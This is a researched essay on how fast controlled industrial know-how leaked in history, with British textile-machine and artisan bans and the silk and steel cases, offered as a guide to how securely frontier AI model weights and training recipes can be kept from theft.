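# How fast controlled industrial know-how has leaked, and what that implies for frontier AI model weights

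## What does it mean for know-how to leak, and how is the rate measured?

Know-how is the knowledge needed to make or do something, and it can be held in documents, equipment or workers' skills. It leaks when it reaches someone its holder meant to exclude, whether through a thief, a departing employee, a smuggled machine or a careless conversation. Holders often have good reason to keep know-how from rivals. Governments have banned the export of machines, forbidden craftsmen to emigrate and classified weapon designs, while firms lock up drawings and require employees to keep secrets.

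Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, describe what may be the earliest recorded case of state-sponsored industrial espionage, in which two monks smuggled silkworm eggs from China to the Byzantine Empire in the sixth century and broke the Chinese monopoly on silk production. The companies that build frontier AI models, meaning the most capable models of their day, are among the newest holders of closely guarded know-how. Their industry is young, so most of the evidence on how long such know-how takes to leak has to come from older secrets. That evidence needs careful reading because "it leaked" can mean several different things.

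### Three kinds of knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, so they can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Bread recipes and engineering drawings are examples. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, such as a baker's feel for when dough has been kneaded enough, which a beginner with the same recipe lacks. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." These definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge come from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whom Carrigan (2007) quotes in *Learning to build the bomb*.

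Embodied knowledge is knowledge built into an object. The owner of a bread machine can make a decent loaf by pressing a button, without knowing how long the dough needs or why. The designers' knowledge is in the motor, the timer and the heating element, so anyone who buys or steals the machine can use that knowledge. They do not gain the ability to design a better machine, or even to repair this one.

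Knowledge can move from one kind to another. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now any laboratory can buy a standard machine that performs the procedure, and its users need training only on that machine.

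Tacit knowledge can also become explicit, sometimes all at once. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers lost a significant number of uranium centrifuges before they found out that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands. The machines spin at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions per minute, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance them. Finding this out probably also took Iran weeks of work, yet the instruction to wear gloves fits on one line. Some tacit knowledge, unlike how to knead dough, is merely unwritten, and can leak as easily as any document once somebody writes it down.

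### What an AI developer holds

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and a short program that runs them. During training, a computer gives the model huge quantities of text, images or practice problems, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt, repeating this many times. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file, the program and enough suitable computers can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes that file for anyone to download. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's service and never receive the weights.

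The training recipe is the set of choices that produced the weights: the data and its proportions, the algorithms, the settings, and the order of the steps. Much of it exists as code, configuration files and internal notes. Laboratory expertise is the staff's skill at designing training runs and experiments, noticing when one is going wrong, and fixing it.

A thief who stole only a model's weights could use the model but would not learn how to train its successor. To use a stolen training recipe, they would still need data, computers and somebody able to carry it out. It is harder to say whether the weights and the recipe each behave more like a machine, a document or a skilled worker, but which historical cases are a fair guide depends on this.

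### Three dates in one leak

An outsider may hold the drawings for years before making anything with them. In an invented example, a glassworks starts using a new process for toughened panes in year 0. In year 2 a clerk sells the drawings to a firm abroad. That firm's furnaces crack and its panes come out cloudy. It doesn't make a pane it can sell until year 9, after it has hired away one of the glassworks' original foremen. Its costs stay high for another decade. In year 20 the foreign firm matches the glassworks on price and supplies half of its own home market.

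The escape lag is the time from the originator's first use of the know-how until an outsider first obtains it, which here was two years. The working lag runs from the same starting point until an outsider first uses the know-how successfully, which took nine years. Competitive use at scale took twenty. A critic of the glassworks' secrecy will quote two years and a defender will quote twenty, and both figures are correct.

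Economic history draws the same distinction. Wilkins (1974), in *The Role of Private Business in the International Diffusion of Technology*, separates the mere transfer of a technology across a border from its absorption, when local people can and do use it in production. For cotton in India, Wilkins suggests two possible measures of the delay. The shorter ends with the first efficient mill that Indians own, manage and mainly operate, and the longer ends when modern Indian mills make, say, half the country's cotton textiles. Both measures start when British machine-made cloth arrived in India, rather than when the machines were first used in Britain, so readers of a published lag need to check which event it starts from as well as which event it ends with.

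Wilkins also tentatively suggests testing whether a technology has taken hold by asking if the business would fail or suffer serious disruption if the foreign technicians left. By that test, the glass firm's success in year 9 is doubtful as long as it depends entirely on the hired foreman.

The time between the dates depends on what leaked. A buyer who has only drawings must rebuild the missing skill, and Dennis argues that lacking such skill makes a programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early, but doesn't usually stop it. If the clerk had smuggled out a working furnace with its controls already set, the buyer might have made good panes within weeks, and the first two dates would have been almost the same. The third would still have come later, because the buyer would have needed money, materials and more furnaces.

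East Germany shows that far more know-how can escape than is put to good use. Its foreign intelligence service, part of the Ministry for State Security (the Stasi), logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West between 1968 and 1989, by Glitz and Meyersson's count. Most of the economic benefit came from relatively few high-quality items. In the published version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The gain still left East Germany far behind, and a count of the documents lost would have suggested a much larger one.

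### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the chance that know-how still secret at the start of a year leaks during that year. If the rate is a constant r, the share of secrets still intact after n years is (1 − r)^n. At 20% a year, about 80 of 100 secrets are left after one year, 33 after five and 11 after ten.

At that rate the average secret lasts five years, but about two-thirds are lost sooner because a few long-lived ones pull the average up. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists advising the Pentagon, also guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years. If the panel assumed a constant rate, about one secret in five would be lost within the first year, which fits its advice not to rely on secrecy for more than a year where the information was vital. Its estimate covered independent discovery by others as well as espionage, so it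 describes how long a country remains the only one to know something, which may be less time than the country could keep the information from spies.

The leak rate depends on how many people know the secret. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a simple model of this for conspiracies. If each of N insiders has an independent chance p of giving the secret away in a year, the yearly leak rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at about four in a million, the lowest value Grimes derived, the yearly rate is about 0.4% for a secret shared by 1,000 people and about 12% for one shared by 30,000.

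If the leak rate is constant, a secret that has survived ten years is exactly as likely to escape in the next year as a new one. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls such a process memoryless. Real secrets often don't follow this pattern. The leak rate for a weapon system's secrets, for example, goes up once the system enters service. The Defense Science Board pointed out that many more people then learn how the system works, and that tight classification may no longer be realistic.

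In a mixed collection of secrets, the leak rate tends to fall over time because the secrets that leak most easily go first. Suppose half of a collection leaks at 40% a year and the other half at 5%. In the first year, 22.5% of the collection leaks. By the sixth year, nearly all the remaining secrets belong to the slower-leaking half, so only about 8% of what remains leaks that year, although no individual secret has become safer. A single yearly rate is still a useful summary, but it will mislead anyone who applies it to a secret of an unusual kind or age.

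### Which leaks reach the record

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The method assumes that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. This implies a yearly rate of about 12% for a secret that lasted six years and about 3% for one that lasted 25 years. Grimes then converted that rate into a rate per insider. The calculation could not include secrets that never came out. Grimes concedes that this may raise the estimate, but argues that deliberately generous head counts lower it.

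Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, rejects the estimate, building on the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, so nobody knows what share of all secrets have been exposed. The generous head counts don't solve this problem, because they don't show how many secrets are missing from the sample. Industrial secrets differ from conspiracies, for example in that few engineers leak a furnace design out of conscience, but the gap in the evidence is the same. Coady also points out that exposure is not always failure, because many secrets only need to last until they have served their purpose. Similarly, an industrial process that leaks after its owner has moved on to a better one does the owner little harm.

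The historical record of leaks has two biases with opposite effects. The first is that famous leaks are over-recorded, which makes leakage look faster than it was. Historians can write about a spy trial or a lost monopoly, but they usually have nothing to work from when a method stayed in one workshop until nobody wanted it. The Defense Science Board argued partly from famous cases, such as how quickly the Soviet Union learned of American wartime work on nuclear weapons.

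Quiet thefts are under-recorded, so leakage looks slower than it is. Soviet intelligence took Western technology on a large scale in the 1970s. According to Weiss, in *Duping the Soviets*, a few American officials suspected this but had no documentation until 1981, when a KGB colonel working for French intelligence supplied 4,000 documents on the programme. A list of known leaks drawn up in 1980 would have missed most of it. The Stasi's database of stolen information survived the fall of the Berlin Wall only by luck. Some leaks are never documented because they happen in conversations between engineers at competing firms. Von Hippel (1988) observes in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of what engineers need to know is unpublished, and that the people most likely to have it are often their counterparts at those firms.

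A hypothetical example shows how much these gaps matter. Over ten years, 30 of 100 secrets leak and the leaks become widely known, thieves take another 20 without anyone noticing, and the other 50 stay secret. Five of those 50 later become famous for having stayed secret.

| Who is counting | Escapes seen | Secrets counted | Share escaped in ten years | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
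| A historian using published accounts | 30 | 35 | 86% | 18% |
| A security officer with the full list of secrets, who sees only the detected leaks | 30 | 100 | 30% | 3.5% |
| Someone who knows everything | 50 | 100 | 50% | 7% |

The historian and the security officer count the same 30 leaks, but their yearly rates differ by a factor of five only because they divide by different numbers of secrets that could have leaked. Without a count of those secrets, a list of leaks shows that leaks are possible and gives some idea of the routes, but it isn't enough to calculate a rate.

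The denominator should also account for time. If researchers track ten secrets for a combined 60 years and six leak, the rate is six leaks per 60 secret-years, or about 10% a year. A secret that hasn't leaked when tracking ends still adds its years to the denominator. Ideally, researchers would fix the list of secrets before anyone knew which would leak.

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly their technology reached rivals, instead of starting from notorious thefts. He found that the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year. A survey of this kind includes ordinary secrets that no historian would write about, but firms can report only the leaks they know of. The figure is an escape lag, meaning the time until rivals had the information. It doesn't measure how much longer they took to make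 anything with it.

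## How well did Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines work?

British governments tried to keep technology from foreign rivals by making it a crime to export various machines (1695 to 1843) and for skilled artisans to emigrate (1719 to 1824). During those years British inventors mechanised cotton spinning and weaving, and foreign manufacturers wanted four of their machines in particular. The spinning jenny let one worker spin many threads at once by hand. The water frame drew out cotton between rollers, usually ran on water power, and made strong yarn. The mule combined the two methods and made finer yarn. The power loom mechanised weaving.

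### What the laws covered

In 1695, Parliament banned the export of the frames used for knitting stockings. In 1719, it extended the restrictions to artisans with *An act to prevent the inconveniencies arising from seducing artificers*, where "seducing" meant recruiting them for work abroad. Later acts raised the penalties and added trades. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973), the historian David Jeremy counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799. The table gives the main penalties, as officials summarised them in The Gazette, the government's newspaper.

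| Act | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1719 | Recruiting an artisan to work abroad | Up to £100 and three months in prison; for a repeat offence, twelve months and a fine of any size |
| 1719 | Practising or teaching a trade abroad, and not returning within six months of an official warning | Loss of all property in Britain, of the right to inherit there, and of the status of a subject |
| 1750 | Recruiting an artisan to work abroad | £500 per artisan and twelve months; for a repeat offence, £1,000 per artisan and two years |
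| 1750 | Exporting tools for making woollen or silk goods | £200 and loss of the tools |
| 1774 to 1786 | Exporting machines for the cotton, iron or steel trades | Similar to those for woollen and silk tools |

Some historians, including Jeremy, date the first two acts to 1718 and 1749, because the parliamentary session for each act spanned two calendar years. According to the summary in The Gazette, the last group of acts covered parts, models and plans as well as complete machines, so Parliament was trying to control both explicit and embodied knowledge.

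The law could do little to an artisan who had already left Britain unless he owned property there or expected to inherit some. It was harsher on an artisan who was still in the country. A magistrate could order his arrest on a sworn complaint, and a court could then imprison him until he gave security that he would stay.

The emigration ban applied only to foreign countries, so a spinner could legally sail for Philadelphia in 1774, when it was still under British rule, but not after American independence. Parliament was stricter about tools. The 1774 act had apparently stopped wool cards, the wire brushes that straighten fibres before spinning, from going to the American colonies, since Parliament passed *An act to repeal so much of an act* in 1775 to allow it.

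The government's notices suggest that the penalties didn't deter people much. In 1773 it reprinted the laws in The London Gazette because artisans had been going abroad in spite of them. It was still issuing the same warning in April 1814 (Luddite Bicentenary, 2014).

In May 1824 a select committee under the radical MP Joseph Hume reported that many able artisans had emigrated despite the ban. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the committee found that stopping a determined artisan was extremely difficult, "if not impossible". It also found that the law kept some emigrants from coming home because they believed they would be punished. Parliament ended the emigration ban that year. The ban on exporting machines lasted until 1843, with a growing number of exceptions.

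### Watching the ports

The fullest study of enforcement is Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), which draws on the papers of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement. Jeremy concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and harder to enforce between 1780 and 1843, despite the officials' great ingenuity.

Enforcement relied on people who had other work to do. Customs officers searched ships, magistrates acted on complaints, and British consuls could deliver the six-month warnings to artisans abroad. The main obstacle for an artisan trying to leave was an oath at the customs house. William Huskisson, the president of the Board of Trade, said in February 1824 that the law had led to nothing but perjury, according to Hansard's *Artizans machinery combination laws*. Jeremy found few documented cases of such perjury, though successful lies would rarely have been recorded.

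One emigrant who did leave a record, Samuel Mearbeck, reached Boston with his cutlery tools and wrote home about it in 1817. The American customs officers asked how he had got away without taking a false oath. Mearbeck answered with a line from the satirical poem *Hudibras* saying, in effect, that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it. The officers laughed and had him repeat it so they could write it down.

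British customs officers mostly watched imports, which made the ban on exporting machines hard to enforce, even though a crate of machinery should have been easier to stop than an artisan with a cover story. William Gladstone, who moved the ban's repeal in 1843 as president of the Board of Trade, explained the difficulty in a speech recorded in Hansard. Officers could still seize a smuggled import after it had passed the port, but they could not seize an export once the ship had sailed. Britain had no general system of export duties, so nobody examined every outgoing parcel, and Gladstone thought the country would never pay for the staff to do it.

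Smugglers took machines apart and sent the pieces separately, or used the coastal trade, where shippers didn't have to declare a foreign port. Some lied about the contents. One exporter boasted of having shipped 500 spiral cutters, a part used in finishing woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters". Hume told the Commons in February 1825 that customs officers had testified that they found it very hard to tell prohibited machinery from the permitted kind (Hansard).

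To encourage seizures, the 1750 act gave officers half the proceeds when seized tools were auctioned. According to Gladstone, these auctions had become a way around the law. A few parts of a machine were worthless to anyone who didn't have the rest, so the original owner could buy them back for a nominal sum and export them after all.

The MP Charles Hindley, who opposed repeal in 1843, disputed that the ban was unenforceable. He conceded that the customs house might be the wrong place to enforce it, and proposed requiring machine-makers to give the government a regular list of everything they built. He said workmen and neighbours always knew when a machine was for export. No government had tried this, so we know only that a ban policed mainly at the ports failed to keep machines in. Controls on the much smaller number of workshops might have worked better, but would have required a lot of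 inspection.

### Licences and "tools"

From the mid-1820s the Board of Trade also allowed a good deal of machinery to be exported. It had discretion to license exports that would not harm British manufacturers. Under Huskisson's guidelines, it could approve heavy machines that contained a lot of raw material but was to refuse recent, ingenious ones made from very little metal.

Weight was a poor measure of the know-how in a machine. In a February 1841 debate (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*), the MP James Emerson Tennent complained that customs let the most ingenious machines through if they were heavy enough. He understood that the test in practice was whether a screw an inch and a half in diameter drove the machine.

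Most "tools" could be exported without a licence, and by then the word covered machines that made other machines, including planing machines 20 to 30 feet long. In the same debate, the Manchester MP Mark Philips quoted a machine-maker who said that the tools exported in each recent year would nearly have equipped eight or ten of the largest machine works in Britain. A Belgian firm could therefore import English machine tools and, after 1824, hire English mechanics to run them, but it could not legally import the finished spinning machines that such tools were used to make. Tennent compared this to giving away a tree while refusing to part with the fruit.

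The licences also gave smugglers cover. An exporter with permission for a large order sent it in instalments and counted each one against the total. The machines travelled in pieces, so officers could hardly check that they matched the licence. One applicant whom the Board refused replied that the machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

Recorded exports of machinery rose from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840, at the official values customs used. In 1843 the MP Joseph Brotherton guessed that smugglers took out twice as much machinery as went through the customs house, but he had no way of counting it.

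### What smuggling cost

Smugglers charged a percentage of the machine's value, and these prices are the best measure of how much trouble the law caused. In evidence that Charles Babbage quotes in a book reprinted by HackerNoon, the engineer Alexander Galloway put the rate at 30 to 40 per cent, with a discount for large quantities. Smugglers bringing watches and lace from France to England charged about 10 per cent. In 1841 the machine-makers' committee reported rates of 40 to 50 per cent for bulky machines and 10 to 25 per cent for small ones, with an average of 25 per cent for the contents of a whole cotton mill.

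Most of these figures come from people who wanted repeal. They had reason to understate the price, to show that the ban was easy to evade, but also to overstate it, to show that the ban was a heavy burden. These opposing motives are some reassurance that the price isn't wildly wrong.

Gladstone used similar numbers to argue that the ban achieved almost nothing. He estimated that a foreign manufacturer paid 20 to 30 per cent more than a British one for an equally good machine. If Britain repealed the ban, the foreigner would still pay about 10 per cent for carriage and 10 to 15 per cent in import duty, so even at the upper end of that range he would save only 5 to 10 per cent. Opponents of repeal had themselves put machinery at no more than 5 per cent of the value of the goods. On these figures, the ban handicapped a foreign rival by no more than a quarter to a half of one per cent of the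 value of his cloth.

The ban probably cost foreign rivals more where it was still strict. Flax machinery could not be exported under licence, and Tennent said that foreign buyers were paying 50 to 75 per cent over the English price for smuggled machines. He gave the example of a new flax mill in Ghent that had cost £8 a spindle, when better machinery cost £4 10s to £5 a spindle in Belfast. The Ghent building had room for 50 per cent more spindles than it held, which may explain part of the gap.

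### The people who left

France was recruiting British workers before there were any cotton mills worth copying. Its most effective agent was John Holker, a Catholic and Jacobite born near Manchester in 1719, who worked for the French government's Bureau de Commerce for several decades. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he obtained samples, tools and minerals from England and enticed experienced workmen to France. He mainly sought skills in finishing, dyeing and bleaching cloth and in making sulphuric acid, but also in steel, files, leather, furnaces and firebricks.

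Even with a state's backing, Holker struggled to recruit workers because of obstacles unrelated to British law. *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, a Grace's Guide paper that draws on the historian J. R. Harris's study of Holker, quotes Holker as writing that it was "no small matter" to find a suitable dyer. Capable and well-behaved men were reluctant to leave home. A dyer who did come could not make himself understood, and French employers sometimes dismissed such workers after learning the secret from them.

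Estimates of how many artisans left vary widely. Duncan Weldon writes in *ASML and the West's technology dilemma* (Engelsberg Ideas) that at least 1,000 are known to have gone to France between 1710 and 1800, or about 11 a year. Grace's Guide reports that a witness told the 1824 committee that about 16,000 had arrived in France in 1822 and 1823 alone, while the ban was still in force. The first figure is a minimum because it includes only people whom historians can trace. The second covers practically every industry and includes people who soon went home. Emigration must have grown a great deal after the Napoleonic Wars, but these two figures are too different in scope to show by how much.

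Samuel Slater, the best-known emigrant, was born in Derbyshire in 1768. He started work in a cotton mill at ten and served an apprenticeship there, learning to build and run water frames. According to Jeremy, he decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded John Hague for building a textile machine and was supporting a society to promote manufactures. Hague's reward was £100. Slater emigrated at 21, posing as a farmer, and landed in New York in 1789. He went to Rhode Island instead of Pennsylvania and had water frames spinning there by the end of 1790. He was young and had no estate, so he had little to lose from confiscation under the 1719 act.

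The water frame also reached America by another route. In June 1790 William Pollard of Philadelphia petitioned for an American patent on a frame based on the one Richard Arkwright had patented in England in 1769. The copy of the drawing that Jeremy examined appears to show only two pairs of rollers where Arkwright had used four, which would have seriously limited how far the machine could draw out the cotton. It also includes a mechanism for winding the yarn evenly that another Englishman had patented in 1772, so Pollard's information was fairly recent, even though he had lost an essential part of Arkwright's design.

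### How long the machines took

The table separates the escape lag from the working lag for each machine. The American dates come mainly from Jeremy, and the French and Dutch dates for the water frame come from Weldon. The rest, including the dates of first use in England, are the usual ones in general histories of the textile trade.

| Machine | First use in England | Destination | Escape date (lag) | Working date (lag) |
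|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | About 1765 | France | 1771 (6 years) | Uncertain |
| Spinning jenny | About 1765 | United States | 1774 (9 years) | 1775 (10 years) |
| Water frame | 1769 | France | By 1779 (at most 10 years) | Uncertain |
| Water frame | 1769 | Netherlands | By 1785 (at most 16 years) | Uncertain |
| Water frame | 1769 | United States | 1789 (20 years) | 1790 (21 years) |
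| Mule | 1779 | United States | 1783 (4 years) | Uncertain |
| Mule | 1779 | Low Countries | 1798 (19 years) | About 1800 (21 years) |
| Power loom | 1785 (patent) | United States | 1810–11 (about 25 years) | 1814 (29 years) |

Weldon writes that water frames were "to be found" in France by 1779 and in the Netherlands by 1785, but gives no source. At best, these are the latest dates by which the frames could have reached each country. Jeremy's evidence on the water frame concerns America, so it can't confirm them. According to the summary in Grace's Guide, Harris describes many French trades as still fairly primitive in the middle of the century, which is a reason to expect a gap between the first frame and the first successful mill.

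The mule that reached Philadelphia in 1783 has the shortest escape lag in the table, at four years, but it was useless on arrival. Joseph Hague, the mechanic who had built the city's first known jenny, could not put it together. Many imported machines sat idle because the necessary skills were missing. The four-year figure therefore measures only how long the mule's parts took to reach America.

For the power loom, by contrast, counting from the first patent makes the American lag look too long. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design on a visit to Britain in 1810 and 1811, some 25 years after the first English patent. But the early looms worked badly, and British weavers adopted power looms in large numbers only in the nineteenth century. The lag is much shorter when measured from the first looms worth copying.

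By about 1840 new machines seem to have been reaching foreigners very soon after they appeared in Britain. Tennent had visited a technical institute in Berlin that displayed originals or models of every complex textile machine in use in England. His hosts told him they received improvements as soon as these appeared in Britain. They could also combine several English patents in one machine, which patent law prevented in England. The patent system had also helped foreigners copy machines, as Hume pointed out in 1824, because an inventor had to describe his machine clearly enough for another machinist to understand it, and any foreigner could get a copy of the description from the Patent Office.

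### Did the bans buy time?

Weldon says most economic historians think the bans worked, because the laws raised the cost of copying Britain and materially delayed its rivals even though skilled workers and machines slipped through. Even Gladstone conceded that the ban had seemed to protect a monopoly "for some time" in its early days. According to Hansard, an opponent of repeal in the Lords still thought in August 1843 that Britain could keep its advantage. Jeremy, the 1824 committee, and nearly everyone who had to enforce the law disagreed that the bans worked.

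The two views are compatible. Customs officers who called the law unenforceable meant that they couldn't stop a determined smuggler, but a smuggler's 25 per cent charge still made machines more expensive for foreign mills. The smuggling prices are good evidence that the law raised costs between the 1820s and the 1840s. They are much weaker evidence that it delayed foreign manufacturers by years, because they don't show how many waited instead of paying, and they date from long after the jenny and the water frame had reached other countries.

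The export ban also gave foreigners a reason to learn to build machines themselves. In 1826 Manchester machine-makers petitioned Parliament about foreigners who had come to the city to hire artisans. According to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, these visitors said they wouldn't bother if they could buy the machines. Henry Labouchere, a former president of the Board of Trade, said in 1843 that the choice was between exporting machinery and exporting the mechanics who made it. Losing mechanics was worse than losing a smuggled machine, because they could start a machine-building industry abroad. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although 1838 was a year of heavy speculation.

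Weak demand abroad, rather than the law, may have delayed the spread of British machines. Labour was cheaper on the Continent, as British manufacturers often complained, and a machine that saves labour is worth less where labour is cheap. The law's effect is also hard to isolate in the American figures. The jenny, which arrived while emigration to the colonies was still legal, took about ten years to come into use there, and the water frame, which arrived after independence, took 21. The emigration ban might account for the difference, but so might the war, or the fact that a set of water frames needs a mill, a river and an investor, while a jenny fits in a cottage.

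Prices can help show whether supply or demand limited the spread of machines abroad. Supply was the obstacle if foreign manufacturers offered well above the English price for a machine and still couldn't get it, and demand was the obstacle if smugglers could find few customers. By this test the law was a real obstacle by the 1820s. Similar prices from the 1770s and 1780s would be far more useful, because the lags were longest then.

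In the early 1840s the government relaxed the ban on exporting cotton machinery but kept it for flax machinery, and Gladstone reported the effects in Zurich. Workshops there gave up making cotton machines because they couldn't compete with Lancashire. Zurich's manufacturers were ready to order flax machines from Leeds if they could be shipped without risk, and would otherwise buy them from France or Belgium. So the ban changed where manufacturers bought their machines, but there is little sign that it still kept them from getting any. Gladstone's information came from machine-makers who wanted the ban repealed, and order books from both trades would be better evidence.

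Scotland would make a good comparison, because the bans didn't apply between it and Lancashire. Scottish cotton spinners at first bought all their machinery from Lancashire, but according to the English manufacturers they very soon learned to make their own. The time they took is roughly how long copying needed when workers and machines could move freely and everyone spoke the same language. The bans could reasonably be credited with delaying a foreign country only if it took much longer than Scotland did and its mill owners wanted the machines just as much.

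Even then, some of the credit would belong to the mill owners. In a later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, Jeremy finds that cotton technology spread mainly through migrant artisans and that secrecy was the greatest barrier. British manufacturers built high walls around their mills and turned strangers away at the gatehouse. Artisans were also unwilling to teach foreigners, because they knew that sharing their skills would eventually lower their wages.

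## Why were machines and drawings rarely enough without skilled people?

Foreign manufacturers who got a machine or a drawing past customs often couldn't make anything with it. Epstein's *Transferring Technical Knowledge and Innovating in Europe, c.1200-1800* (2005) concludes that before industrialisation not one innovation spread through print alone. The claim is hard to check, because a craftsman who copied a device from a book would have left little trace. But the French official Trudaine de Montigny expressed much the same view in 1762, in a remark that opens the 2006 version of Epstein's paper. He thought crafts would never pass from one nation to another in writing, because only watching and practice could train people for the work.

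### What the buyer still lacked

Someone who had only a drawing often didn't know how big to make the parts. Until the seventeenth century, measured plans were practically unknown outside architecture. Drawings of machines were pictures that left sizes, proportions and many essential details undefined. A model at least gave the proportions, but inventors often found that a machine that worked as a model failed at full size.

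The owner of a complete machine could measure it, but to build a second one he needed suitable materials and workers who could keep each part within its tolerance, the largest error in size that would still let the machine work. Even inventors had this problem. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) describes how James Watt built an experimental steam engine in Scotland in 1768 but got stuck because the cylinder was flimsy and fitted badly. Watt understood the design better than anyone, but he made little progress until he moved to a large metal works in Birmingham in 1774.

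Someone also had to adjust and repair the machine. The brass gears of early textile machines wore out fast, so a mill with no one who could cut new ones would soon have stopped. The Hollander beater, a Dutch papermaking machine, took more than a century to reach France. Epstein attributes the delay to a shortage of people who could build and repair it.

The owner also had to tell a fault from normal running. If a new machine rattles, a beginner doesn't know whether it always rattles, and may take apart a working machine or keep running a damaged one. An experienced operator can tell, but may not be able to explain how. A Spanish inquiry into the training of ship's pilots found many who couldn't explain how to use an instrument but used it very well when they had it in their hands.

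### The silk mill in Zonca's book

Silk throwing is the twisting of raw silk into thread strong enough for a loom. *Silk Mills in the Early Modern Italy* (Comino and Gasparetto, 2020) traces the water-powered version to Bologna in the mid-fourteenth century. A water wheel turned a tall frame inside a fixed circular one that held the spools and reels. Leather-covered rods on the turning frame spun the spools by rubbing against them, while slanting rods turned the reels step by step. This twisted each thread as it passed from spool to reel.

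Bologna tried to keep the mill secret. In 1601 its court sentenced a spinner, Ugolino Menzani, to death in his absence for taking the technology to Modena, although he argued that Modena already had such mills. Three years later an artisan from Modena applied for a patent on one in Venice. Another man from Bologna, Pinardi, brought the mill to Piedmont, in north-west Italy, according to MuseoTorino, a site on the history of Turin.

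Vittorio Zonca published a detailed description of the mill, with engravings, in 1607. The economic historian Carlo Cipolla pointed out that the Bodleian Library in Oxford had a copy on its open shelves by 1620. But England had no successful mill of this kind until 1721, when John Lombe and his half-brother Thomas finished one in Derby. John had visited Piedmont in about 1716, where, according to the BBC's *Killed for spying*, he crept into a workshop after dark and sketched the machines by candlelight. He had already worked in an English silk mill, so he had some idea what to look for, and he brought some Italian craftsmen home with him.

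Some of what Lombe needed may have been too obvious to Italians for anyone to write down. Silk twists well only in warm, damp air. The Italian climate supplied the warmth, so an Italian author had little reason to mention it. In Derby the Lombes had to heat the mill, and their 1718 patent explained how.

The 114 years between Zonca's book and the Derby mill overstate how long missing skill held England back, since few people there may have wanted such a mill for much of that time. The first known attempt was by Thomas Cotchett, Lombe's former employer, who opened a mill in Derby in 1702 or 1704. It used Dutch machinery and could not make good thread, according to Revolutionary Players' *Thomas Lombe*, a local history page. The Lombes succeeded less than twenty years after Cotchett's attempt, and that gap is a fairer measure of the delay for people who were trying. However, Cotchett doesn't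 seem to have worked from Zonca's engravings, so his attempt isn't a clean test of them.

While the Derby mill was still the only one in the country, a writer quoted in Chaloner's *Sir Thomas Lombe (1685-1739) and the British Silk Industry* doubted "whether all the Men now living in the Kingdom could make such another". The writer was asking for public money to build more mills and was probably exaggerating. The Lombes' patent ran out in 1732 and a competitor set up in Stockport that year, so by then the patent may have been a bigger obstacle than a lack of skill.

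### Coal and steel in France

Coal-based processes were harder to copy than machines because much of what mattered happened inside a furnace. Workers had to hold a high, even heat for days, using coal whose composition varied greatly between mines. Generations of British furnace men had learned how their local coal behaved in a particular process, and almost none of this was written down. The historian J. R. Harris, whom Kelly and colleagues quote, called these skills "unanalysable pieces of expertise". Imported samples were little help, because a finished bar of steel doesn't show how hot the furnace was.

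France had plenty of theory. Gaspard de Prony's 1790 engineering textbook had a better chapter on steam engines than anything available in English. French inventors also designed important machine tools decades before the British, or a few years before in one case, but nobody in France developed them further.

Steel gives the clearest comparison. In 1740 the English clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman found how to make high-quality steel by melting it in clay crucibles. Competitors in Sheffield soon copied him. The French government paid for repeated attempts to match British steel, but these failed, so France kept importing British files throughout the century. The process was just as secret in Sheffield as in France, but Huntsman's neighbours already knew how to work with coal, clay and steel.

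The French therefore recruited British workers, and kept doing so despite the 1719 act (Harris, *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*). The English writer Arthur Young came across some of these workers while travelling in France between 1787 and 1789, and his notes are quoted in *Skills and the Diffusion of Innovations from Britain in the Eighteenth Century* (Mathias, 1975). At Nantes, the French had known nothing about casting cannon solid and then boring them until Wilkinson, an English manufacturer, arrived. Four Englishmen from Arkwright's mills ran the cotton mill at Louviers, which Young thought the most considerable in France. If absorbing a technology means that a business could survive its foreign technicians leaving, Louviers probably had not absorbed it.

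Some of the delay in France would have happened anywhere. Henry Cort patented a coal-fired method of making wrought iron in 1783 and 1784, but customers would not buy the iron in place of the traditional kind until the early 1790s, after years of experiments at a large Welsh ironworks. If British ironmasters with a patent and plenty of skilled men needed most of a decade, a French ironmaster could hardly have succeeded in two years.

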